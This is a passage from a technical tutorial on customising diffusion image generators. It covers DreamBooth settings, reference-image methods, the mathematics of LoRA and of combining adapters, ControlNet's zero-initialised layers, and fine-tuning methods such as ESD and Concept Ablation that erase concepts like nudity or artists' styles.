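The first row measures language drift, the model's tendency to draw the subject when asked for any member of its class. Images generated from prompts such as "a dog" were compared with photographs of the subject, again using DINO. Without the loss, these images scored 0.664, close to the 0.712 for images meant to show the subject. The loss lowered the score to 0.493, but Ruiz and colleagues give no figure for the unmodified Imagen, so it is unclear how much drift remained. The loss also made images of the subject slightly more diverse but slightly less like the subject.

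The class noun made a bigger difference to likeness. In a test on five subjects, the DINO score was 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none.

### Choosing the settings

The settings above are a reasonable starting point, and later users have changed them only moderately. Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-Personalization Rank*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with the same learning rate, 800 steps and $\lambda=0.5$. More steps bring the images closer to the photographs but increase the risk of overfitting. Judging by the test with and without the loss, a lower $\lambda$ should improve the likeness a little but make the model worse at generating other members of the class.

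The choice of layers to train affects storage as well as quality. Full DreamBooth changes 859.5 million weights in the version of Stable Diffusion that *ShadowPEFT* used, so every subject needs its own copy of the network, about 1.7 GB at two bytes per weight. Custom Diffusion, by Kumari and colleagues, trains only the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers, plus the embedding of a new token. Laria and colleagues note that even this small change causes language drift, so the method still needs the prior-preservation loss. Custom Diffusion also depends on separate cross-attention layers, which FLUX does not have. *Stencil* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the U-Net usually gives the best likeness but scales poorly to large models. For large models, most people now train a LoRA, which Shenaj, Errica and Carta (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Created Equal*, call the de facto method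 for personalised images.

It helps to save the model every hundred steps or so and run the same few prompts on each saved version. Overtraining then shows up in several ways:

- The subject keeps the pose, angle or background of the photographs when the prompt asks for something else. Ruiz and colleagues saw copies of the training pictures mainly when the prompt resembled the original setting.
- The prompt "a dog", without the identifier, produces the subject.
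- Harsh, fine-grained patterns cover the image. In *ShadowPEFT*'s tests, LoRA and a variant called DoRA learned a bowl of berries early on, but later versions had severe artifacts of this kind.

Some faults have other causes. In Ruiz and colleagues' tests, a backpack changed colour with its surroundings, and the model failed to produce some unusual settings, such as the International Space Station. They suspect that the base model had learned too little about such scenes, or that its training images rarely showed the subject and the setting together. Training for fewer steps would probably not fix either problem.

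### Reference images instead of training

Many current models accept photographs of a subject along with the prompt and need no training for each new subject. They learned to carry a subject from one picture to another during their original training. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) lists several closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana 2, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro and Reve 2.1. OpenAI has since updated its model twice. According to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the November version keeps characters and products consistent while a user edits them. Open-weight options include FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-Edit. *Scaling Multi-Reference Image Generation with Dynamic Reward Optimization* (2026) notes that the small FLUX.2 [klein] runs on a consumer graphics card with 13 GB of memory.

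This weakens the case for changing the weights when no wording can describe a subject, because a photograph can now do so instead.

On the DreamBooth benchmark, such models have overtaken DreamBooth itself. *CopyCat* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured a DINO score of 0.754 for UNO, an open model based on FLUX. Zheng and colleagues then trained a tiny LoRA for three seconds to make UNO reproduce a single picture exactly, and used that same LoRA for all subjects. The DINO score rose to 0.800, and the CLIP-T score of 0.300 was close to DreamBooth's. Part of the lead must come from the base model, since FLUX is far stronger than the Stable Diffusion of 2022. The score of 0.800 is also higher than the 0.774 that Ruiz and colleagues found for real photographs. If the two evaluations are comparable, the generated images resemble the reference photographs more than other photographs of the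 same subject do, perhaps because they repeat the pose or the lighting. At that level, a higher score may no longer mean a better likeness, and Zheng and colleagues write that current models lose fine details.

Kilrain and colleagues designed a stricter test, for which they generated new pictures of ten individual animals from each of five species. MiewID, a network trained to recognise individual animals, then ranked about 100 real photographs, ten per animal, by their similarity to each generated picture. The score is 1 if all the photographs of the right animal come first, and about 0.14 if the order is random. Real photographs scored 0.80 on average.

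| Species | DreamBooth | FLUX Kontext | IP-Adapter-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.720 | 0.435 | 0.564 |
| Leopard | 0.669 | 0.385 | 0.429 |
| Cow | 0.483 | 0.580 | 0.324 |
| Zebra | 0.406 | 0.335 | 0.166 |
| Giraffe | 0.401 | 0.470 | 0.279 |

DreamBooth had the best average of the seven methods in the test, but FLUX Kontext, a version of FLUX.1 that takes an image as input, did better on cows and giraffes. On the ordinary DINO score, averaged over the five species, the winner would have been IP-Adapter-Plus, which feeds image features into SDXL. It scored 0.84 to DreamBooth's 0.76, although the zebras it produced were hardly recognisable as individuals. It often copied the background of the reference photograph and got the stripes wrong. When Kilrain and colleagues used bird species instead of individual animals, IP-Adapter-Plus beat DreamBooth in all three groups, probably because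 its base model already knew the species.

*Decomposing Subject-Driven Image Generation via Intermediate Structural Prediction* (2026) attributes the lost details to the way many methods without training compress the reference into one overall description, which averages out fine patterns and lettering. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) finds a similar weakness in EasyControl and OminiControl, two such methods for FLUX, and concludes that a faithful likeness still requires fine-tuning on the subject.

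None of these tests includes the strongest closed models, but Ren and colleagues included them in a comparison using about 300 people's faces. LoRAs trained on one person often gave a closer likeness than reference images, but the picture quality was worse and the results varied more. Combining several people's LoRAs to show them together worked especially badly. Reference images lost likeness with repeated editing. For GPT-Image-2, similarity to the person's face fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 after four further edits. Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, whose product won the comparison. LoRA also had an advantage when generating new scenes, because it learned from a set of photographs while the closed models received only one.

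The case for fine-tuning is stronger for someone who must use an open-weight model. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) tests how well models combine several reference images, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. GPT-Image-2 scored about 89 out of 100, and FLUX.2, the best open model, scored 51. Users cannot train closed models such as GPT-Image-2 on their own subjects. If a closed model gets a dog's markings wrong, they can only supply better photographs or switch to an open model and fine-tune it. Trying a reference image before fine-tuning takes a few minutes, and the owner should compare the markings by eye, since the DINO score can be high even when they are wrong.

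## Training small added modules with LoRA and ControlNet

A full DreamBooth run produces a new copy of the whole denoising network for each subject, such as a dog or a backpack. LoRA and ControlNet avoid this by freezing the base model and training a separate module. People use LoRA mainly for subjects and styles, and ControlNet for inputs such as a pose or a depth map.

### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed the method at Microsoft for language models. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and a fine-tuned copy for each task takes 350 GB. They suspected that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself, so that far fewer numbers could describe it. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

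$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where

- $W$ is the frozen matrix of the base model, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns;
- $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, so their product has the same shape as $W$;
- $r$ is the rank, a small number that the user chooses before training;
- $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the change.

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, a rank-8 adapter has 8,192 entries in each of $A$ and $B$. Together they have 16,384 entries, 1.6% of the 1,048,576 in the full matrix.

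The rank limits how varied the change can be. When the layer receives a list of 1,024 numbers, $A$ condenses it to eight, and $B$ expands those eight into 1,024 numbers that the layer adds to its usual output. The added part is always a weighted sum of the eight columns of $B$. A low-rank change can still affect any prompt, because the data for every prompt passes through the same layer.

Before training, the program fills $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros. The product $BA$ is then zero, and the model starts out identical to the base model. To see why only one of the matrices can start at zero, let $x$ be the layer's input and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, meaning how the loss responds to a small change in each output number. The gradients for the two matrices are

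$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial B}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,g\,(Ax)^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}g\,x^{\top}$$

$B$ starts at zero, so the gradient for $A$ is zero at first. But $Ax$ is not zero, so the first step changes $B$, and $A$ changes from the second step on. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero and the adapter would never learn.

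Hu and colleagues divide by $r$ so that users need to retune less when they change the rank. This seems to work. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study of language models, the best learning rate for LoRA changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. It was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so someone switching from full DreamBooth to a LoRA will probably need a higher learning rate.

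For images, the exact rank seems to matter little. *Prompt to Polyp* (2025) tried ranks from 4 to 256 when training FLUX and Kandinsky 2.2, another image generator, to produce medical images. Quality hardly depended on the rank, and it varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random numbers. The researchers chose rank 64 because it made training slightly more stable. *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) also recommends moderate ranks as the best compromise between quality and use of computing resources.

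### Strength and merging

Someone who uses a finished adapter can multiply its effect by a strength $s$:

$$W' = W + s\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

At $s=0$ the model is the base model, and at $s=1$ the adapter acts as it did in training. Doubling $s$ doubles the change to the weights but does not necessarily double the effect on the image, because each changed layer passes its output to the next. This fits the sudden drop in content similarity that Wu and Summa measured between strengths of 0.75 and 1.

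A program can keep $A$ and $B$ in their own file and add their contribution each time the layer runs. It can also merge them into the model by calculating $W'$ once and storing it in place of $W$. A merged model has the same size and speed as the base model. Hu and colleagues considered this a major advantage over earlier adapters, which inserted extra layers. In their test on a medium-sized GPT-2, those layers made a single request 21% to 30% slower.

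Keeping each adapter in its own file saves storage. At rank 4, with adapters only on the query and value matrices, the file for a customised GPT-3 shrinks from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred customised versions then take up about 354 GB, including the base model, instead of 35 TB. A server can also hold one base model and many adapters in memory and, as Thinking Machines point out, process requests for different adapters together. Small, separate files have also made it easy for people to share their work, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes the growing number of ready-made adapters on Civitai and Hugging Face.

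### Combining several adapters

People who download adapters often want to use two at once, for instance one for their dog and one for a painting style. The usual method is a weighted sum, which *Cached Multi-Lora Composition for Multi-Concept Image Generation* (2025) writes as

$$\hat W = W+\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,B_iA_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i=1$$

with the scaling factors left out. If the weights $w_i$ are equal, two adapters each act at half strength and four at a quarter, so each concept becomes fainter. Another method averages the small matrices before multiplying them. For two adapters with equal weights, this gives

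$$\tfrac12(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac12(A_1+A_2)=\tfrac14B_1A_1+\tfrac14B_2A_2+\tfrac14\,(B_1A_2+B_2A_1)$$

Each adapter now has a quarter of its strength, and the last term combines matrices that were not trained to work together. This method also requires both adapters to have the same rank.

Some adapters combine with few problems. LCM-LoRA, which reduces the number of generation steps from dozens to about four, can be added to an adapter for a particular task and still produce good images, according to the survey *Efficient Diffusion Models* (2025). Adapters for a subject and a style are harder to combine. *NP-LoRA* (2025) found that simple merging often distorts the subject or weakens the style. A few directions account for most of an adapter's effect, and two adapters trained separately may rely on overlapping directions. ZipLoRA therefore looks for a different mixture of the two in each layer,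 as described in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026).

Merging LoRAs works worst when one picture must show several people. *LILAC* (2026) scored how well models preserved each person's identity in such pictures. For DreamBooth subjects trained as LoRAs and then merged, the score fell by 0.585, to 0.098. This drop may overstate the loss of likeness, because *LILAC* describes interference between merged LoRAs as a threshold effect, in which a face can fail the test while keeping some likeness.

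*Modular Customization of Diffusion Models via Blockwise-Parameterized Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) suggests that merged adapters blend faces because of language drift, a problem known from DreamBooth. An adapter trained on one man also makes the prompt "man" produce people who look very much like him, so two such adapters associate the same word with different faces. This is a hypothesis illustrated with sample images, but it fits the problems Ren and colleagues had combining people. If it is correct, reducing language drift should also make adapters easier to merge.

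Researchers have tried at least three ways around the problem. Orthogonal Adaptation, which aims to keep the adapters' changes from overlapping, kept its identity score at about 0.745 in *LILAC*'s comparison. *LILAC* adds the subjects one at a time instead of merging the adapters, so every extra person requires another pass. It scored 0.861 and 0.877, partly because it used stronger base models. *TARA* (2025) makes each adapter respond to its own token. With two concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reached a DINO score of 0.426, compared with 0.294 for ordinary merging, but its score fell to 0.335 with four concepts.

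*Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting* (2026) warns that other active LoRAs may weaken a character's likeness even when that character is alone in the image. It is therefore safer to switch off any LoRA that the prompt doesn't need.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Most careful comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning use language models. Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning only if the adapters covered all layers, especially the large ones between the attention layers, which Hu and colleagues had left out, and the dataset was small enough for the adapter's capacity. LoRA learned more slowly when the dataset exceeded that capacity, and very large batches of examples put it at a further disadvantage. *Time-Incremental Continued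 Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern when new facts were taught to a model with a billion weights. The smallest adapters did slightly worse than full training, and larger ones matched it or did slightly better.

LoRA also needs less computation per training step. For a matrix with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, full fine-tuning takes about $3N^2$ multiplications per input: $N^2$ for the output, $N^2$ to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and $N^2$ for the gradient of the weights. LoRA replaces the last $N^2$ with $6Nr$. With $N=1{,}024$ and $r=8$, LoRA takes 68% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

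Four photographs of a dog are unlikely to exceed an adapter's capacity, so LoRA should suit this kind of training. *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2025) provides some direct evidence from training FLUX.1 Dev to match images to their prompts more closely. Full fine-tuning took far more computing power and storage than LoRA, was very sensitive to the learning rate, and reduced image faults no better.

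How much LoRA protects what the model already knew is less clear. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that it "learns less and forgets less" than full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that LoRA forgets less when language models have learned the new task equally well, but at high learning rates it forgot more than full fine-tuning. LoRA also forgot more with $\alpha$ fixed at 8 than with $\alpha=2r$, although accuracy on the new task was about the same.

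Shuttleworth and colleagues traced the forgetting to what they call intruder dimensions. Any matrix can be split into directions ordered by how strongly it acts along them. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusts the base model's strong directions, while LoRA often adds strong new ones, the intruders, that are unlike any of the existing ones. In a model trained on mathematics, the researchers reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength, and forgetting fell by a third while accuracy fell by only 0.1%. Weakening ordinary directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, which suggests that the intruders are a cause of it.

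Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, challenge the idea that LoRA inherently causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B with both methods at many learning rates and saved versions during training. For every LoRA version of GPT-2, a fully fine-tuned version had forgotten less and learned at least as much, and the Llama results followed the same pattern. This held when fine-tuning used the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as the original training. When they compared only versions trained at the learning rate that was best for the new task, they got the same result as Biderman and colleagues. LoRA's reputation for less forgetting may therefore come partly from comparing it with full fine-tuning at a high learning rate.

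The studies also disagree about training on several tasks in a row. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an early language model, and measured forgetting of 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But the LoRA model ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%, so it must have learned less in the first place. Shuttleworth and colleagues merged each adapter into the weights of a similar model before training the next one. After six tasks, LoRA had caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning, and the lowest ranks had caused the most. They take this as a reason to keep adapters separate.

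*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other adapter methods in 12 settings, including language tasks and teaching an image generator a particular cat. LoRA forgot least in nine of them, and the three exceptions included the cat at rank 8. This makes LoRA a sensible choice among adapters, but it does not show that LoRA damages an image model less than carefully tuned full fine-tuning does. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) notes that nothing in standard LoRA prevents $BA$ from interfering with the knowledge stored in $W$.

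### How ControlNet adds an input

A LoRA trained on images of a dog doesn't let the model take a sketch or a pose as input. One way to add such an input is to train all the base model's weights to use it, as Stability AI did for its depth-map model. ControlNet instead freezes the base model and trains a copy of part of it to process the new input. In Stable Diffusion, the copy includes the 12 encoder blocks and the middle block, which make up 13 of the U-Net's 25 blocks.

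Let $\mathcal F(x;\Theta)$ be the output of one frozen block, with $x$ as the block's input and $\Theta$ as its weights. With a ControlNet attached, the output becomes

$$y'=\mathcal F(x;\Theta)+\mathcal Z_2\Big(\mathcal F\big(x+\mathcal Z_1(u);\,\Theta_c\big)\Big)$$

where

- $u$ is the condition, for instance a pose drawing that a small network has reduced from 512 × 512 pixels to the 64 × 64 grid of the latent;
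- $\Theta_c$ are the weights of the trainable copy, which start out equal to $\Theta$;
- $\mathcal Z_1$ and $\mathcal Z_2$ are zero convolutions, layers that mix the numbers at each location of the grid and whose weights all start at zero.

The copy receives the image in progress together with the condition. Zhang and colleagues add the copy's outputs to the middle block and to the twelve links that carry information from the encoder to the decoder. The frozen decoder then runs as usual on the altered values.

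Because $\mathcal Z_2$ outputs only zeros at first, $y'$ equals the output of the original block, and the model generates the same images as before. Starting from zero also protects the copy's existing ability to interpret images, because a randomly initialised connection would send the copy noisy gradients from the first step. When Zhang and colleagues tried randomly initialised connections, the results were about as poor as with a much simpler network, and they concluded that training had destroyed that ability.

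### Why a layer that starts at zero can learn

It might seem that a layer full of zeros would stay that way. At one location, a zero convolution turns the inputs $I_j$ into the outputs

$$Z_i=b_i+\sum_j W_{ij}\,I_j$$

with all $b_i$ and $W_{ij}$ at zero. Training depends on how the output responds to a small change in each quantity:

$$\frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial b_i}=1,\qquad \frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial W_{ij}}=I_j,\qquad \frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial I_j}=W_{ij}=0$$

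The derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the input $I_j$, whatever the weight's current value. So as long as the input is not zero, the gradient reaches the weight and the first training step moves it away from zero.

For example, a layer with one input, $I=2$, should output 1, but with $W=b=0$ it outputs 0. If the loss is the squared error, its gradient is −4 for $W$ and −2 for $b$. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step changes $W$ to 0.2 and $b$ to 0.1, which raises the output to 0.5. The gradient for the input is zero in this step because $W$ is zero, but it is −0.2 in the next step.

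The whole ControlNet therefore starts learning in stages. In the first step only $\mathcal Z_2$ changes, because its zero weights block the gradient from reaching the copy and $\mathcal Z_1$. Once those weights are no longer zero, the copy and $\mathcal Z_1$ begin to learn too. $\mathcal Z_2$ can learn in the first step because the copy starts with the base model's weights and so gives it a non-zero input. In LoRA, the random matrix $A$ likewise gives $B$ a non-zero input.

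### Training and sudden convergence

Zhang and colleagues train a ControlNet with the ordinary noise-prediction loss on images, captions and matching conditions. They replace half of the captions with empty text so that the network learns to recognise what a condition shows without help from the prompt. The training sets in their supplement range from 20,000 segmentation maps, which mark the area each object occupies, to three million edge drawings. In one test, training on only 1,000 edge drawings still produced a recognisable lion.

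For thousands of training steps, a ControlNet generates good images that don't match the condition. Then, usually within 10,000 steps, it abruptly begins to follow the condition. In one run with a drawing of an apple, the output still didn't match the drawing at step 6,100 but did at step 6,133. Zhang and colleagues call this change "sudden convergence". The zero convolutions explain why the images look good throughout training, but not why the change is so abrupt.

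Image quality therefore doesn't show how well training is progressing, and someone who stops after 5,000 steps because nothing has happened may be stopping too early. It is better to generate images from the same few conditions every few hundred steps and compare their outlines with the input.

### How well ControlNet follows the condition

In the user study with sketches, ControlNet's average rank among five methods, where 5 is best, was 4.22 for quality and 4.28 for following the condition. Because these are ranks rather than marks out of five, they depend on which methods were compared. The closest competitor was ControlNet-lite, which replaces each copied block with a single layer and averaged 3.93 and 4.09. ControlNet's lead is narrow for a study with only 12 judges, ten of whom had no artistic training.

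The copy makes a bigger difference when the prompt is uninformative. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, ControlNet-lite fails to interpret a sketch if the prompt is empty or does not name the object, while the full ControlNet still produces a suitable image. The full ControlNet can also handle a prompt that contradicts the sketch, such as "delicious cake" with a drawing of a house.

A test with segmentation maps measured accuracy automatically. Zhang and colleagues generated images from the maps, used another network to segment the images, and compared the result with the original map. The score is the area on which the two maps agree, divided by the area that either covers:

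| Images | Overlap with the map |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.58 |
| ControlNet | 0.35 |
| ControlNet-lite | 0.32 |
| Latent diffusion model trained from scratch | 0.31 |

Even real photographs score only 0.58, because the segmentation network makes mistakes. ControlNet scores well below that, so it often puts objects in roughly the right place without reproducing the map exactly. General image quality, as measured by FID, also got worse, from 6.09 for Stable Diffusion without a condition to 15.27 for ControlNet. Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on FID here, since a ControlNet that ignored its input would keep the better score of 6.09.

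ControlNet sometimes misinterprets the condition. It turned one drawing of a glass of water into what looked like farmland seen from above, and the prompt "a glass of water" did not correct the mistake. In such cases, a clearer drawing or a different type of condition may help more than a longer prompt.

Control can also be too strong or too weak because of classifier-free guidance, which multiplies the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. Suppose the user gives no prompt. If the condition enters both predictions, they are identical and guidance has no effect. If it enters only the prompted one, the entire difference comes from the condition, and a guidance scale of 7 multiplies it by seven. Zhang and colleagues add the condition only to the prompted prediction, but give each connection a weight of $64/h$, where $h$ is the size of the block's grid. An 8 × 8 block, which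 mainly affects the overall layout, therefore gets eight times the weight of a 64 × 64 block. For looser control, a user can switch the ControlNet off halfway through generation, so the result need not keep the exact shapes of the input.

Several ControlNets can be used together. Zhang and colleagues added the outputs of one for depth and one for pose, with no special weighting. They showed examples but did not measure how often this succeeds. They also attached their ControlNets to Comic Diffusion and Protogen 3.4, two models that other people had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion, without retraining anything. This works because such models keep Stable Diffusion's architecture and probably still have similar internal values.

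### ControlNet and newer models

A ControlNet for Stable Diffusion does not fit FLUX because FLUX has no encoder, decoder or links between them. The block equation applies to any type of block, so developers can copy some of the transformer's blocks instead. However, the number of added weights grows with the size of the base model. Copying half of the 12 billion weights in FLUX.1 would add six billion.

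Transformers also allow a simpler design. They already process text and image patches as one sequence, so a developer can cut the condition image into patches and append them to that sequence, without adding a separate copy of the model's layers to read it. OminiControl and EasyControl do this on FLUX and train only LoRAs, so they serve the purpose of a ControlNet but are as small as an adapter. With models that accept reference images, such as FLUX Kontext and FLUX.2, it makes sense to try a pose drawing or depth map as an ordinary reference first, and to train a module only if the model doesn't follow the reference closely enough.

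### Removing a module

The "permanent" rating by Prasad and colleagues is wrong for a module stored in its own file. If the user detaches a ControlNet or sets a LoRA's strength to zero, the model generates exactly the same images as the base model from the same starting noise, so any damage to unrelated images also disappears. Undoing full DreamBooth requires a saved copy of the original weights.

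Merging removes this convenience. The merged file contains only the sum $W'$, with no record of which part came from the adapter. The owner can restore the original weights from a saved copy, or subtract $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ if the adapter file still exists. Hu and colleagues suggest subtraction as a quick way to switch between tasks. Subtraction may leave tiny differences because computers round the stored weights, so a saved copy is safer. Someone who receives only the merged model normally cannot separate the adapter from the original weights.

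Further training after a merge makes the adapter file less useful for undoing the merge. Suppose a user merges an adapter for a painting style and then fine-tunes the merged model on images of a dog. The fine-tuning adjusts weights that already include the style, so subtracting the adapter afterward gives neither the base model nor the model that training on the dog alone would have produced. To get either one, the user would have to start again from the saved base model.

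Being able to remove an adapter easily helps a user who is experimenting with styles, but it is a weakness for a developer who releases an open model with an adapter that erases a concept, since anyone can leave the adapter file out. Merging the adapter into the model's weights before release prevents that, but if the unmodified base model is already public, users can download it instead.

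## Removing a concept by fine-tuning

People mostly want to remove sexual content, real people, the styles of living artists, and protected characters such as Snoopy from image generators. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that creators should be able to withdraw their work from a model at any time. They also remove memorised images, training pictures that the model reproduces almost exactly.

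One way to remove a concept is to delete the unwanted pictures from the training data and train the model again. Stability AI filtered out explicit images before training Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). Gandikota and colleagues tested the result with I2P, a standard set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 still generated 417. Users also complained that the filtering had made pictures worse. A developer who relied on retraining would have to repeat it for every artist who later asked to be removed, so most work on erasure starts from a model that is already trained.

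### Deriving the training target

Gandikota and colleagues designed ESD to make a model produce an image less often the more clearly the image shows the concept:

$$P_\theta(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where

- $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the probability that the frozen base model produces the image $x$;
- $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ is the probability, according to that model, that the description $c$ fits the image;
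- $\eta$ is the strength of the erasure.

By Bayes' rule, $P(c\mid x)=P(x\mid c)\,P(c)/P(x)$. Substituting this, taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to the image gives

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\,\big[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big]$$

$P(c)$ disappears because it does not depend on the image. Each remaining gradient shows how to change the image to make it more probable. A diffusion model already estimates these gradients, because for a noisy image $x_t$ the gradient is approximately $-1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ times the predicted noise. This factor is the same in every term, so it cancels and leaves the target introduced earlier:

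$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a scale of $-\eta$. The derivation describes images made without a prompt, but ESD uses the result as the target for the prompt $c$. Given the prompt "nudity", the edited model should produce what the base model produces without a prompt, but with nude images less likely. The target doesn't specify what should appear instead.

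Guidance at generation time strengthens the erasure. In the earlier example, the unprompted prediction was 0.2 and the target was 0.1. If training reaches that target and leaves the unprompted prediction unchanged, a guidance scale of 3.5 gives $0.2+3.5\,(0.1-0.2)=-0.15$, compared with 0.55 in the base model.

### One training step

ESD keeps two copies of the denoising network, the frozen base model $\theta^*$ and the copy $\theta$ that it edits. To erase nudity, each training step does the following:

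1. The edited copy starts from random noise and partly generates an image for the prompt "nudity". The program stops it at some step $t$ and keeps the unfinished image $x_t$.
2. The frozen model predicts the noise in $x_t$ twice, once with the prompt "nudity" and once with an empty prompt.
3. The program combines the two predictions into $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$.
4. The edited copy predicts the noise in $x_t$ with the prompt "nudity". The loss is the squared difference from the target, $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\|^2$.
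5. The optimizer adjusts the edited copy's weights to reduce this loss.

Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, with one image per step and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Training needs no outside images because the model generates its own. But the loss has no term that protects other prompts, unlike DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss.

### Which layers to train

ESD has two main variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the U-Net's other layers. Cross-attention brings in the prompt, so ESD-x mainly affects requests that mention the concept. The other layers help draw an object such as a car even if the prompt doesn't name it, so ESD-u removes a concept more broadly.

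Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for erasing a named artist's style. When they erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, other artists' pictures also lost features they shared with his. For nudity they recommend ESD-u, because many I2P prompts lead to nude images even though they don't mention nudity. With $\eta=3$, ESD-u reduced the share of inappropriate images generated by I2P's sexual prompts from 35% to 12%, while ESD-x reduced it only to 23%.

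Erasing one phrase with ESD-x can also weaken the concept under other names. Gandikota and colleagues trained five models to erase paraphrases such as "Parisian Iron Lady" and then prompted each for 100 pictures of the Eiffel Tower by name. The tower appeared in an average of 38 pictures per model, compared with 79 from the base model.

### The original results for ESD

The following results date from 2023 and apply to Stable Diffusion 1.4. To test the removal of styles, Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x on four contemporary artists, including Kelly McKernan and Thomas Kinkade, and on the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Thirteen participants saw five real works and one further image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it:

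| Further image | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| Generated in the artist's style, no erasure | 3.21 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Generated with the artist's name as a negative prompt | 2.22 |
| Generated with SLD steering away from the artist | 2.00 |
| Generated after ESD-x | 1.12 |

ESD-x clearly removed the resemblance. Its images scored far below real work by similar artists, so it removed more than the features that distinguish an artist from close peers. The study did not test whether the images were still good.

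For objects, Gandikota and colleagues trained ten ESD-u models, each with one class erased. They generated 500 images of each class, and an image classifier checked how many it could recognise:

| Erased class | Recognised before | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Golf ball | 97.4% | 5.8% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 23.8% |
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 12.6% |

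Erasing "church" often removed only the crosses and left the building. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found the same problem when using ESD to erase churches, and ESD was the least effective at removing objects of the methods it compared. Average recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

For nudity, ESD-u with $\eta=1$ reduced the number of flagged I2P images by 83%, from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for the retrained Stable Diffusion 2.0. Raising $\eta$ to 3 and 10 increased the reduction to 88% and 92%, but made the model progressively worse at generating ordinary objects. Ziv and Sharif consider I2P too mild and use more explicit prompts.

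### Choosing what appears instead

Kumari and colleagues published a different method, Concept Ablation, at about the same time. The user names an anchor concept, and training makes the model generate images of the anchor when prompted for the target concept. The team replaced Grumpy Cat with "cat", Snoopy with "dog", Nemo with "fish", R2D2 with "robot", and an artist's style with ordinary paintings.

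To remove Grumpy Cat, they ask ChatGPT for 200 prompts about cats and generate 1,000 pictures from them with the base model. They then insert "Grumpy" into each prompt. Apart from a weight for each step, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\big\|\,\text{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_a)\big]-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\,\big\|$$

where

- $x_t$ is a picture of an ordinary cat with noise added;
- $c_a$ is the anchor prompt, such as "photo of a cat";
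- $c$ is the target prompt, "photo of a Grumpy Cat";
- $\text{sg}$ means that training treats the prediction inside the brackets as fixed, so that only the prediction for Grumpy Cat moves.

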